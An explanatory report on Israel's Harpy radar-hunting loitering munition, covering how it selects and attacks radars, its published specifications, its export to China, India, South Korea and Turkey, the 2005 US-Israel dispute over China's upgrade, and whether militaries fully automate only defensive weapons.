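# Radar-hunting loitering munitions and the claim that militaries fully automate only defense

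## What does it mean to say that militaries fully automate only defense?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, and most of them protect a ship, a base or a vehicle against missiles and shells that arrive faster than a person can respond. This pattern is the basis for a common claim, called the defensive condition, that militaries accept full automation only for defending against incoming attack.

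The Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun mounted on ships of the Royal Navy and other navies, fits the claim that militaries fully automate only defense. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without human approval, an exception usually justified on the grounds that it is defensive. The Harpy, an Israeli drone exported to many countries, does not seem to fit. It flies to an area, searches for enemy radars and dives onto one with no further human input. The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) reported that more than 30 nations had supervised defensive weapons for attacks too fast for people to handle, while the Harpy could search a wide area and detonate without human approval. Either the claim is false, or it is looser than it sounds, or the Harpy is not quite the fully automated offensive weapon it appears to be.

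### The terms

Governments have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon system, and much of the international debate has borrowed the American one, as *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes. That definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a further update within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may not be final. The definition depends on what the operator does and, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses, not on technical sophistication. A simple circuit therefore qualifies if it picks its own target, even though an advanced image-recognition program that hands its findings to a person for approval does not.

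Britain's defense ministry once used a stricter definition, reserving "fully autonomous" for machines able to understand "higher-level intent". Tom Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023, criticized this standard as very high and possibly unattainable. By that standard neither the Phalanx nor the Harpy is fully autonomous, so the puzzle would disappear, but only because the definition had changed.

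An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A Patriot air-defense battery is an example when its crew lets it launch by itself but can still abort. The Pentagon counts such weapons as autonomous, according to the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service reserves "full autonomy" for weapons with no supervisor, and CNAS likewise described the supervised defensive weapons as not fully autonomous and the Harpy as fully autonomous. Under that narrower definition, the claim that militaries fully automate only defense is backwards, since the clearest case of full automation is a weapon that searches for its targets. The claim makes sense only if "full automation" covers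 every weapon that picks and engages targets without a human decision on each one, supervised or not.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. With a fire-and-forget missile, for example, a person chooses the tank and the missile steers itself there. It is less clear how broad a "specific target group" may be. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade sending a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it is uncertain whether the original human selection still allows the drones to hunt for them one by one.

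Point defense is short-range defense of a ship, vehicle or base against missiles and other projectiles about to hit it. The standard example is the Phalanx, a gun that chooses targets by a simple procedure. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the gun's computer checks whether a detected object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the thing the gun protects, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects on a collision course whose speed falls within limits the crew can adjust. This procedure picks out objects that behave like missiles, without identifying them as missiles.

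A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can circle over an area before diving onto a target. The American Switchblade 300, typical of the newer kind, weighs about 2.5 kilograms and fits in a soldier's backpack. Its manufacturer says a person must approve each strike and can call one off. Most loitering munitions are remotely controlled. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified only four operational types that could find, track and attack targets fully autonomously after launch, all Israeli: the Harpy, two successors to it, and a smaller drone called the Orbiter 1K.

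### Why defense gets the exception

The usual case for automating point defense has four parts. First, an incoming missile leaves a crew only seconds to respond, and even Britain's Rapier, a ground-based air-defense system, takes six seconds to launch after detecting a target. Second, the protected area is small, so the weapon can reach only what comes near. Third, the targets are objects, so a mistake is less likely to kill someone. Fourth, a crew is watching and can stop the weapon. An earlier edition of the Pentagon's directive contained a rule that closely followed these reasons. It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to select targets for "local defense" of manned bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks (those with too many projectiles to handle one at a time), but barred them from selecting people. Newer proposals reflect the same reasoning. In April 2026, the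 advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement, with an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems.

Of the reasons for automating the Phalanx, only the lack of time for a human to respond is inherently specific to defense, and even that is a matter of degree. A weapon sent to attack can also be confined to a small area or restricted to targeting objects, such as radars, rather than people. Most of these reasons could therefore apply to some attacks as well.

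Human error weakens the argument from supervision. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, took it for a descending combat aircraft and decided to fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that a human supervisor can be a source of error as well as a safeguard. Watts adds that operators of air-defense systems have sometimes lost track of what the machine was doing as their job shrank from controlling it to watching it.

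### Three versions of the claim

People who say that militaries automate only defense may mean quite different things.

The strict version of the claim is that no military accepts full automation in attack. One clear case is enough to refute it. The weapon must choose its own targets, and it must do so in an attack rather than in response to something already incoming. An armed force must also have accepted it in that role, by buying it for that purpose or using it that way. A prototype or a sales brochure is not evidence of this. A defender of the strict version can dispute whether the Harpy meets any of these conditions. But if "defense" is stretched to cover whatever militaries turn out to have automated, the claim can never be wrong, and it can no longer be used to predict what a military will refuse to do.

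The strict version can also be true of one country without being true worldwide. Just Security interprets current Pentagon policy as authorizing no offensive fully autonomous weapons and says there are no known reports to the contrary, though it notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. Even if that interpretation is right, it applies only to the United States and doesn't show what Israel or the Harpy's buyers accept.

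On the procedural version, militaries may automate attack but must meet stricter approval requirements first. American policy is the main evidence. The directive requires senior review, in which top officials must approve a weapon before development and again before fielding, but it exempts some supervised defensive weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. Because this version allows for some offensive weapons being approved, a Harpy in someone's arsenal does not refute it. It would be refuted by evidence that autonomous weapons for attack were approved on the same terms as those for defense, or that officials waived the extra review whenever it became inconvenient.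 The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", so it matters a good deal how often that happens.

In its most modest, statistical version, the claim is that full automation in attack is rare. This is close to what Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded in 2017, when they wrote that weapons able to find and engage targets by themselves were mostly defensive and that loitering munitions were the only known offensive type. Refuting the claim requires a count, and the result depends on what is counted. Boulanin and Verbruggen found at least 89 countries with automatic air defenses, while CNAS found more than 30 with supervised defensive weapons. The gap probably reflects different definitions more than disagreement about the facts. Boulanin and Verbruggen also left guided missiles out of their data, yet they describe one, the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, as able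 to search an assigned area for armored vehicles and attack those it finds with no further human input, much as a loitering munition does. Adding such missiles would raise the offensive total, though not necessarily by enough to make full automation in attack common.

Even solid evidence that militaries rarely automate attack would not show why. They may think it wrong, or it may be because a machine has much more difficulty detecting a tank among trees than a missile against the sky. If the reason is technical difficulty, automated attack should become more common as the technology improves.

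A single counterexample defeats only the strict version of the claim. In the same way, one shop open on a Sunday disproves the claim that no shop in town opens on Sundays, but not the claim that few do or that shops need a special license to do so. Showing that no license is really needed would require looking at how the town issues them, and showing that Sunday opening is common would require checking many shops.

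### Four tests of a real limit

On any version of the claim, a pattern in the weapons militaries own does not show that anything is keeping them from fully automating offense. Four kinds of evidence bear on whether anything is, and they may conflict.

Written rules are the easiest to examine. A rule may forbid a weapon or just require approvals and testing, and those requirements count as a limit only if they sometimes change the outcome. It is hard to see from outside whether they do. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through senior review or would. Congress has since required annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, as well as notice of any waiver. These could eventually show how much the rule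 affects outcomes, at least to the legislators who receive them.

What militaries buy is harder to fake than what they say, because it costs money. If they really limited full automation to defense, we would expect them to buy it readily for defense and reject it for attack. Some evidence fits this. The United States, Britain and Germany all began developing loitering munitions that could attack autonomously, and all three gave up, partly because of discomfort with that feature. Other evidence does not fit. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) reports that Fortem, an American company that makes drones for catching other drones, said its customers "without exception" wanted a human in the loop. This is one supplier's account of its own market, but those customers were buying a defensive weapon for use against machines, where we would expect the least hesitation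 about full automation if the limit were real.

Many weapons offer several modes, so owning one does not show how a force uses it. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly complete a whole mission by itself, yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it strikes. The maker of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, built it to work alone but added modes with human control after prospective buyers worried about mistakes. The maker says that all its users now require a person to authorize firing. Aegis best supports the defensive condition when weapons are judged by use, because it serves for both attack and defense but its full automatic mode is reserved for self-defense against anti-ship missiles. Azerbaijan's use of the Harop, one of the Harpy's successors, in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016 also fits, since its forces reportedly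 kept a human in the loop. However, Watts, who has cataloged these weapons from public sources, warns that outsiders generally cannot verify what part the operator played in a strike.

The remaining test is how others react when someone crosses the line between defense and attack. If the norm has any force, crossing it should lead to protests, penalties, or at least denials. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputed this and said that a person carries out the drone's strike missions. A company that rejects such a description presumably considers it damaging, although STM may simply have been correcting the record. Silence is even harder to interpret, because governments may say nothing if they approve, did not notice, or never thought a line had been crossed.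 The Libyan reports also concerned attacks on convoys and retreating fighters, whereas the Harpy attacks radars, so a stronger reaction to the Kargu-2 might reflect a distinction between targeting people and targeting equipment and have little to do with attack and defense.

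## How does a radar-hunting munition find and attack its target?

Ground-based air defenses rely on radar to find aircraft and guide missiles toward them. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) designed the Harpy drone solely for "suppression of enemy air defenses", the military term for destroying or silencing the radars and missiles that threaten a force's aircraft. The Harpy carries an anti-radiation seeker, a passive receiver that steers a weapon toward a source of radio emissions, usually a radar. IAI advertises that a crew can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location". The crew only has to program where it should search and what kinds of radar it should attack.

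### From planning to impact

Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* gives the most detailed public account of a mission. A crew at a ground control center plans a route of waypoints leading to a patrol area and programs each drone. The drone carries an emitter library, a stored list of radar signal characteristics that the seeker compares with the signals it receives. Just before launch, the crew tests the seeker with a device that imitates a radar. A full battery has three trucks with 18 launchers each, so it can put up to 54 drones over an area at once.

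A rocket pushes the drone out of its canister, and the drone flies to the patrol area by itself. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it switches on its seeker when it arrives, which should prevent it from attacking a radar it passes on the way. This safeguard depends on the drone determining its position correctly. Palladyne AI, an American company that markets the weapon, states on its product page *Harpy* that the drone can operate where satellite navigation is unavailable, but doesn't give its accuracy in those conditions.

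Over the patrol area, the seeker searches for radar signals ahead of the drone and to its sides. When it receives one, the drone's computer checks the signal against the library. If the signal matches an entry, the computer ranks the threat using priorities that people set beforehand; otherwise, the search continues. A crew might, for example, rank a radar that guides missiles above one that only detects distant aircraft.

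The drone then dives almost vertically, following the signal down, without anyone approving the dive. Its warhead explodes just above the radar to do the most damage to the antenna and the equipment around it. Scharre and Horowitz write in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) that the Harpy's operators do not know which specific target it is attacking.

If the radar switches off before impact, the drone can abandon the dive and go back to circling. IAI's older product page, which Watts and Bode quote in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), lists this as an "abort" feature. The word can mislead, because brochures for other drones use it for an operator's ability to call off an attack. The Harpy aborts because it has lost the radar's signal, and an operator cannot order it to.

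If no radar appears, the original Harpy destroys itself over an area the crew chose in advance. IAI introduced the newer Harpy NG ("New Generation") in 2016. Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV* reports that operators can load several attack scenarios into the NG, so that if it doesn't find its main target, it goes on to a secondary one or crashes in a set area.

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
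| Choosing the patrol area, route, radar types and priorities | People, before launch |
| Launching | People |
| Flying to the area | Machine, along the planned route |
| Matching a signal to the library | Machine |
| Choosing among several radars | Machine, using preset priorities |
| Diving on a radar | Machine |
| Breaking off when the radar goes silent | Machine |
| Ending a mission without a target | Machine, following preset instructions |

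People choose the area and the kind of target, and the munition then selects an individual radar and when to attack it. There is little dispute about this sequence, but governments and researchers can disagree about whether it makes the weapon autonomous in policy terms.

### Why a simple machine can recognize a radar

A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes from aircraft. It cannot search the sky without transmitting, and anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the pulses.

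A small receiver can often detect a radar from farther away than the radar can detect the aircraft carrying the receiver. Radio signals weaken as they spread out, and the radar's signal travels only one way to reach the drone, while the echo must also travel back to the radar. At distance *R*, the power reaching the drone is proportional to 1/*R*², and the power of the echo reaching the radar is proportional to 1/*R*⁴. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the drone's signal to a quarter and the radar's echo to a sixteenth.

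The munition recognizes a type of radar mostly by comparing measurements of its signal with entries in a stored library. Receivers of this kind commonly measure a signal's frequency, the length of its pulses, the time between them and how often the beam sweeps past. IAI does not publish which of these the Harpy uses. As an invented example, a library entry might cover any signal between 2.9 and 3.1 gigahertz with a pulse every 1.0 to 1.2 milliseconds. A signal at 3.0 gigahertz with a pulse every 1.1 milliseconds would match, but one at 5.6 gigahertz would not. Steering is also simple because it requires only the signal's direction, not the radar's distance or an image of it.

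This explains how engineers could build such a weapon in the 1980s, long before modern image recognition. A tank, by contrast, gives off no signal that identifies it, and it looks different from each angle and under camouflage. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that target-recognition software has existed since the 1970s but gets much worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Artificial intelligence was uncommon even in newer loitering munitions a few years ago. Bode and Watts, in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), looked at 24 models and found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

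A Harpy cannot find a radar that stays silent, is missing from its library, or transmits outside the frequencies its seeker covers. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) explains that modern air-defense radars had been moving to lower frequencies, so IAI gave the Harpy NG a new seeker to detect them. The new seeker reportedly covers 0.8 to 18 gigahertz, while the old one started at 2. A match with the library identifies only the type of transmitter, not who owns it or who is standing beside it, so the Harpy can still attack the wrong target.

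### What the published figures say

Reliable figures for the Harpy are hard to find. IAI's current brochure, *Harpy* (2025), advertises "longer range and extended loitering capability" but gives no number for either. The available figures come mostly from older company material and the defense press, and they often conflict.

Endurance is usually given as nine hours. Ynetnews reports this figure for the Harpy NG and says it is 40 percent more than the previous model's, which implies a little under six and a half hours for the original. Defense Update says the NG can loiter for only about six hours. Part of the difference may be that nine hours is the total time in the air, including the flight to the patrol area.

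Sources usually give the range as 200 kilometers, which Watts and Bode take from IAI's older product page. ArmsNet, an online weapons database of unclear origin, lists 500. Neither figure can be the total distance the drone can fly, because nine hours of flight at the 120 kilometers per hour that Ynetnews reports for the NG comes to 1,080 kilometers. The 200-kilometer figure is more likely how far from the launcher the drone can operate.

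Sources also disagree about the warhead's weight. Ynetnews and Defense Update both give 15 kilograms for the Harpy NG, and Defense Update says the original carried the same. StrategyPage's *Fatal Patience* (2016) gives the original 23 kilograms, and some reference works list 32. StrategyPage may have confused the Harpy with the Harop, whose warhead FlightGlobal puts at 23 kilograms. The same article says operators can guide the Harpy by camera, which is a feature of the Harop and contradicts IAI's description of the Harpy. The 15-kilogram figure seems safer. That is small for a military warhead, but a radar antenna is exposed and fairly fragile.

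### How it differs from an anti-radiation missile

Air forces were already attacking radars with homing missiles, known as anti-radiation missiles, before the Harpy existed. The best known, the American HARM, is launched from an aircraft and follows a radar's signal much as the Harpy does. The way the two weapons home in gives little reason, on its own, to treat them differently. Boulanin and Verbruggen themselves write that loitering munitions in fully autonomous mode work very much like anti-radiation missiles.

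The crew of a loitering munition launches it into an area without knowing whether it will find a target there. By contrast, Scharre and Horowitz explain that crews fire a homing missile at a particular target, and that its short flight and narrow view are meant to keep other targets out of its path. Their example is the Wren, a German torpedo from World War II that ran straight for 400 meters and then homed in on the sound of a ship's propeller. A submarine crew found a ship before firing, because a torpedo sent into empty ocean would probably have been wasted.

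A rough calculation shows how large this difference can be. Suppose a pilot fires a missile at a suspected radar 80 kilometers away, and the missile can find the radar anywhere within 5 kilometers of its expected position. At 2,400 kilometers per hour, about twice the speed of sound, the missile arrives in two minutes.

Suppose a crew sends a Harpy NG to a patrol area 200 kilometers away. At 120 kilometers per hour, the drone gets there in an hour and 40 minutes and has up to seven hours and 20 minutes left to search. IAI does not publish how far away the seeker can detect a radar, so assume 25 kilometers. If the drone flies back and forth along a 40-kilometer line, it covers a strip 50 kilometers wide with a half-circle at each end, or about 4,000 square kilometers.

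| | Missile | Harpy NG |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the commander's information at impact | 2 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes to 9 hours |
| How far a truck at 40 km/h could drive in that time | 1.3 km | 67 to 360 km |
| Ground searched | About 80 km² | About 4,000 km², up to 11 times over |

In this example, the commander's information is between 50 and 270 times as old when the Harpy strikes as when the missile does, and the Harpy searches about 50 times as much ground. These ratios depend on the assumptions, especially the seeker's range. Halving the Harpy's detection distance would reduce its search area to about 1,500 square kilometers, still nearly 20 times the missile's. The larger figures also describe what the Harpy can do, and a cautious commander could set a smaller area or a shorter mission.

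The age of the information matters because battlefields change. A pilot who fires a missile can reasonably assume that the area around the radar will look much the same two minutes later. Eight hours after a Harpy launch, the radar the commander had in mind may have moved away, another may have arrived, and friendly troops may have brought their own radars into the area.

Militaries use the drone mainly because it can search for a long time. A radar crew that notices an incoming missile can switch the radar off for a few minutes. If a Harpy may be overhead, the crew has to keep the radar off for hours or risk being hit, and the radar cannot guide missiles while it is off. The drone can therefore suppress an air defense without hitting anything. It also works well against radars that transmit only briefly, since it may already be close by when one comes on.

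The tradeoff is that the Harpy is slow. At 120 kilometers per hour, it would need 40 minutes to reach a radar 80 kilometers away, which is too long to help a pilot already under threat. Crews therefore have to launch it in advance, before they know exactly which radars will be a problem.

### Versions that keep an operator involved

IAI's Harop, a larger development of the Harpy, adds a camera and a human operator so that it can attack targets whose radar is switched off. The drone flies to a holding area by itself, then the operator watches its video, picks a target, which can be moving, and orders the attack. The operator can still call off the strike after the dive begins. IAI calls the Harpy autonomous and the Harop "man-in-the-loop".

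The operator needs a working connection to the drone. FlightGlobal describes a satellite link that lets the operator select targets throughout a six-hour flight, while StrategyPage's *SEAD For The Frugal And Demanding* (2019) describes a direct radio link that works up to about 150 kilometers away, or farther if another aircraft relays the signal. An enemy may be able to jam such a link. A Harpy that needs no instructions after launch avoids that problem, which gives militaries a practical reason to prefer autonomous drones for flights over enemy territory.

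It is less clear whether the Harop can also attack on its own. Boulanin and Verbruggen say it can, though apparently only when hunting air defenses, and StrategyPage agrees. IAI's own descriptions mention only the mode with an operator. These accounts probably differ because customers receive different equipment. The War Zone reports that the Harop can carry a camera, a passive radar seeker or both, and a drone with only a camera could not hunt radars the way a Harpy does.

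It is also unclear how much human control the Harpy allows. Boulanin and Verbruggen say the Harpy NG has a mode that keeps a person involved, but IAI's announcement describes a new radar seeker in the Harop's airframe and mentions no such mode. Watts and Bode report that IAI developed a data link for the Harpy so that people could designate targets remotely. A particular country's Harpies may therefore allow more human control than the standard brochure suggests.

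The Mini Harpy combines both approaches in a drone weighing about 50 kilograms. It has a radar seeker and a camera, so an operator can inspect the source of a signal before approving an attack. If the radar shuts down, the operator can continue by camera, according to Army Recognition's *IAI's Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025). The drone has a range of about 100 kilometers and carries a 7-kilogram warhead. IAI advertised an endurance of 120 minutes at the drone's 2019 launch, according to Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*. IAI's latest brochure, *Mini Harpy* (2025), lists one hour, while its product page still lists at least 80 minutes.

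When IAI launched the Mini Harpy, it emphasized that operators could stop an attack up to the last moment. Its product page now offers a choice between operator control and fully autonomous operation. According to a report that Watts and Bode cite, the drone attacks transmitting radars by itself but needs human guidance against silent targets. If so, it would select targets by itself only where simple signal matching is enough.

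The 2025 brochure is less clear about this division. It advertises "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets "of all types", but also lists a "man in the loop" to avoid collateral damage. If the automatic mode covers targets that emit no radar signal, the Mini Harpy would have to recognize vehicles and equipment from images, which is much harder than matching a radar signal. "Automatic" could also mean only that the drone tracks and hits a target after an operator has approved it.

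## Who bought the Harpy, how has it been used, and did anyone object to its autonomy?

In the late 1980s the South African arms company Kentron sold IAI its plans for a loitering drone called the ARD-10. IAI developed them into the Harpy, which it first tested in 1989. By then, air forces had been looking for a safer way to attack missile sites for decades. The United States lost more than 200 aircraft to surface-to-air missiles in Vietnam, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, and its crews hunted the launchers by having one aircraft attract a battery's attention while others attacked. A drone could search for and attack the sites without risking a pilot.

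Reference works usually list Israel's armed forces among the Harpy's users, but Israel has published little about how many Harpies it has or how it has used them. Exports of the Harpy are better documented.

### The buyers

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) register of international arms deals for 1995 to 2005, *Trade in and licensed production of major conventional weapons*, lists four foreign buyers of the Harpy. "About" marks the entries that SIPRI considers uncertain.

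| Buyer | Ordered | Delivered | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1997 | 1998–2000 | 100 |
| India | 1997 | 1999–2000 | About 40 |
| China | About 1998 | 1998–1999 | About 50 |
| Turkey | 1999 | 2001–2004 | About 108 |

These total roughly 300 drones. Turkey's 108 would fill two batteries of 54. SIPRI puts their probable price at $76 million, or about $700,000 per drone if launchers and training are included.

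The details of the Chinese purchase are the least certain. It is often described as a 1994 sale worth about $55 million, and American sources also told the aviation magazine Flight International that it took place in 1994. Shichor (2005), in *The U.S. Factor in Israel’s Military Relations with China*, writes that the two countries negotiated the deal in the mid-1990s and that by 1999 Israel had reportedly sold China about 100 drones for $55 million to $70 million. The dates are compatible if China agreed to buy in 1994 and the drones arrived several years later. However, the sources disagree about the number of drones. SIPRI estimates 50, and an anonymous source quoted in DefenceTalk's *Israel’s China-US Weapons Dilemma* said "a few tens".

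A rough comparison of prices suggests that China received closer to 100 drones than 50. At the price Turkey paid, China's $55 million to $70 million would have bought about 80 to 100. If China received only 50, it paid $1.1 million to $1.4 million for each, up to twice the Turkish price. But China may have bought more supporting equipment or negotiated a worse price.

Shichor also mentions a doubtful report that Israel sold a newer model of the Harpy to Taiwan, which would have put the weapon on both sides of the Taiwan Strait. SIPRI's register shows no such sale, and Evron (2013), in *Between Beijing and Washington*, writes that Israel had stopped selling arms to Taiwan in return for China ending its ballistic missile transfers to Arab countries.

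Israel's arms export licensing at the time made it unlikely that anyone would question how a weapon picked its targets. Until 2006, as Evron explains, one unit of the defense ministry both promoted and approved arms exports, and other ministries had little say. Officials refused licenses mainly when sensitive technology might reach a hostile country or group, and they gave much less weight to international arms-control norms.

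### The quarrel over China's upgrade

The American government knew about the sale to China early on. Shichor writes that Israel reported the deal and that Washington was unhappy but did not explicitly object. Defense sources said in *It's nothing like the Phalcon deal*, a January 2005 article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, that the United States had consented, although one of them added that it did so "with gritted teeth".

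A larger deal then made Israeli arms sales to China much more sensitive. In 1996 Israel had agreed to supply China with the Phalcon, an airborne radar system that detects and tracks distant aircraft. The United States feared the system would help China in a war over Taiwan, and pressured Israel into canceling the deal in July 2000. Flight International reported that Israel later agreed to pay China $350 million in compensation.

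The Harpy drew public attention in July 2002, when the *Washington Times* reported that several had appeared in a Chinese military exercise in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. In January 2003, at Washington's request, Israel suspended all negotiations on military exports to China. But later that year it agreed to renew China's stock of Harpy spare parts, and Shichor writes that components from the Chinese drones probably arrived in Israel in August 2004.

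Israeli officials described the work as routine maintenance on drones whose sale the United States had already accepted, but by December 2004 the Pentagon had concluded that IAI was going to upgrade them. The two governments also disagreed about what Israel had disclosed. Shichor says Israel informed Washington of the Chinese request, while the sources in Globes say Israel supplied parts without telling the Pentagon because it assumed the earlier approval covered them. According to FlightGlobal, American officials believed that the Israelis had "lied to them" and that the upgrade used technology the United States had shared with Israel.

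Flight International noted that the Harpy contained no American-made subsystems. The United States therefore could not block the work simply by refusing to license its own parts. But it had other means of pressure. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales* pointed out that many Israeli weapons do contain American technology and that Israel receives billions of dollars in American military aid each year.

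Washington demanded that Israel cancel the upgrade and confiscate the Chinese-owned components, and asked for details of more than 60 recent Israeli security deals with China. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, reportedly wanted Amos Yaron, the director general of Israel's defense ministry, to resign. The Forward's *U.S. Suspends Cooperation With Israel on Fighter Jet* says Feith accused Yaron of concealing what the Harpy deal involved. The Pentagon publicly denied seeking Yaron's dismissal, but Evron writes that Washington demanded the removal of top officials, most notably the director general.

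While it waited, the United States suspended cooperation with Israel on the Joint Strike Fighter, which became the F-35, and on other military technology. Pentagon officials stopped answering Israeli phone calls, according to an Israeli newspaper report relayed by AFP (2005). In July the Israeli defense minister, Shaul Mofaz, canceled a trip to the United States after the Americans demanded a written apology, according to Middle East Forum's *At What Cost Israel-China Ties*. Months of sanctions on a close ally suggest that the Pentagon cared about more than a personal feud, though there may have been one. An Israeli defense analyst had told Globes in January that the whole affair was a personal feud over "a few small, unimportant spare parts".

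The first sign of a settlement came in May, when Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005) reported that Israel would not upgrade the drones and that the United States had dropped its demand to confiscate them. A month later, *Haaretz* reported that Israel would keep the components after all and expected to compensate China. Most later accounts say Israel returned the drones to China in 2005 without the upgrade.

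On August 16, 2005, the U.S. and Israeli defense ministries announced a memorandum of understanding on future Israeli arms sales. A Washington expert familiar with the talks said that ending the Harpy deal would be the first step, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal*. Israel said in November that it had been readmitted to the fighter project.

The memorandum is classified, so its exact terms are uncertain. A Pentagon spokesman said it provided for consultation but gave the United States no veto. Evron, however, writes that Washington required Israel to get American approval for exports of military and dual-use goods to China, and that slow approvals later caused some deals to collapse. The memorandum had a large effect on Israel, which ended its defense trade with China and passed a new export control law in 2007. Israel also moved licensing to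 a separate office within the defense ministry and gave the foreign ministry a formal role. None of the changes Evron describes concerns how a weapon selects its targets.

### Did any government object to the autonomy?

American officials objected to what China might do with the Harpy, but no government appears to have objected during this dispute to the weapon choosing its own targets. In 2004 a commission that advises Congress on China warned that the drones could "detect, attack, and destroy radar emitters". That function makes the Harpy autonomous, but the commission was concerned about whose radars the drones would destroy. The Arms Control Association reports that the commission saw a threat to command centers on Taiwan and American forces nearby.

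Other governments' complaints were also about the countries involved. China told the United States not to meddle in its affairs. Japan's foreign minister asked Israel to end arms sales to East Asia, and Shichor says he meant China. The joint American-Israeli statement announcing the settlement, reproduced in the United Nations' *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005), refers to "technology security" but does not mention autonomy.

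South Korea and Turkey, both American allies, each bought about as many Harpys as China or more, apparently without a similar dispute. India also bought some. The drones selected radars the same way for every customer, so a government opposed to that feature would have had reason to protest each sale.

The details of the upgrade also suggest that autonomy was not the main American concern. Flight International described an improved Harpy with a camera and a data link, through which people on the ground or in an aircraft could assign drones to particular targets. It did not say that China was getting this version, but American officials feared that the Chinese drones would gain sensors that could find switched-off radars, and a camera would help with that. If IAI planned to supply the improved version, the United States was trying to stop a change that would have allowed more human control.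 A government worried mainly about autonomy would have objected more strongly to the original Harpy and might even have welcomed the data link.

This makes it fairly clear that the 2005 dispute was about ownership. Governments' silence about autonomy is harder to interpret. Pentagon officials, at least, followed the Harpy closely and were willing to damage relations with Israel over it, so neither ignorance of the weapon nor reluctance to confront an ally explains their silence. They also had every reason to look for arguments against the deal. If governments had widely agreed that a machine must not choose targets in an attack, the Americans could easily have added that the Harpy did so. They apparently didn't, which is decent evidence that no such norm had much force in 2005, at least for attacks on radars.

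The lack of public objections to the Harpy's autonomy is weaker evidence that governments approved of it. The danger to Taiwan and American forces was already a sufficient argument against China's Harpys, and an objection to autonomy would have applied equally to South Korea's. It would also have been awkward for the United States, which had tried to develop loitering munitions that could attack autonomously. Officials may have raised the subject in private, or disliked the autonomy without thinking it worth a diplomatic quarrel.

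Governments' silence about the Harpy's autonomy in 2005 is weak evidence of what they would accept now. They had no established forum in which to complain about a weapon's autonomy then, and many had probably not considered the question. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011, according to its position paper, ICRC (2021). Governments began discussing such weapons under a United Nations treaty on conventional arms in 2014.

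In March 2016, after the debate had begun, the ICRC brought together representatives of 20 countries, including Israel, the United States and three of the Harpy's buyers (China, India and South Korea). According to the meeting report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), some participants disliked a definition based on selecting and attacking targets because it would cover existing weapons that states regarded as legal. This suggests they wanted to protect weapons already in service, but the report does not name the speakers or link the remark to the Harpy.

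In a discussion of torpedoes and sea mines, another participant worried about weapons that wait for a long time with no possibility of human intervention. That description would fit the Harpy well. It is unclear from the exchange whether the participant spoke for a government.

The ICRC has been more open in its criticism. In a 2021 paper, it objected that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. This applies directly to the Harpy. However, the ICRC proposed banning only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For others, it recommended limits, including on what they can attack, how long they can operate and over how wide an area. It therefore objects partly to particular uses of autonomy, and radars are among the targets that concern it least.

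### Has a Harpy attacked a radar in war?

In its 2025 brochure, IAI calls the Harpy "fully autonomous" and advertises "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat". Together, these claims would mean the Harpy has repeatedly chosen and destroyed radars in war. But IAI doesn't name a war or a customer, or say how many attacks succeeded. It also claims more than 40 years of operational experience, which would put the Harpy in operation by 1985, four years before its first test. The company was probably counting its work on earlier drones. If so, its claim of combat success may also include the record of other products, such as the Harop.

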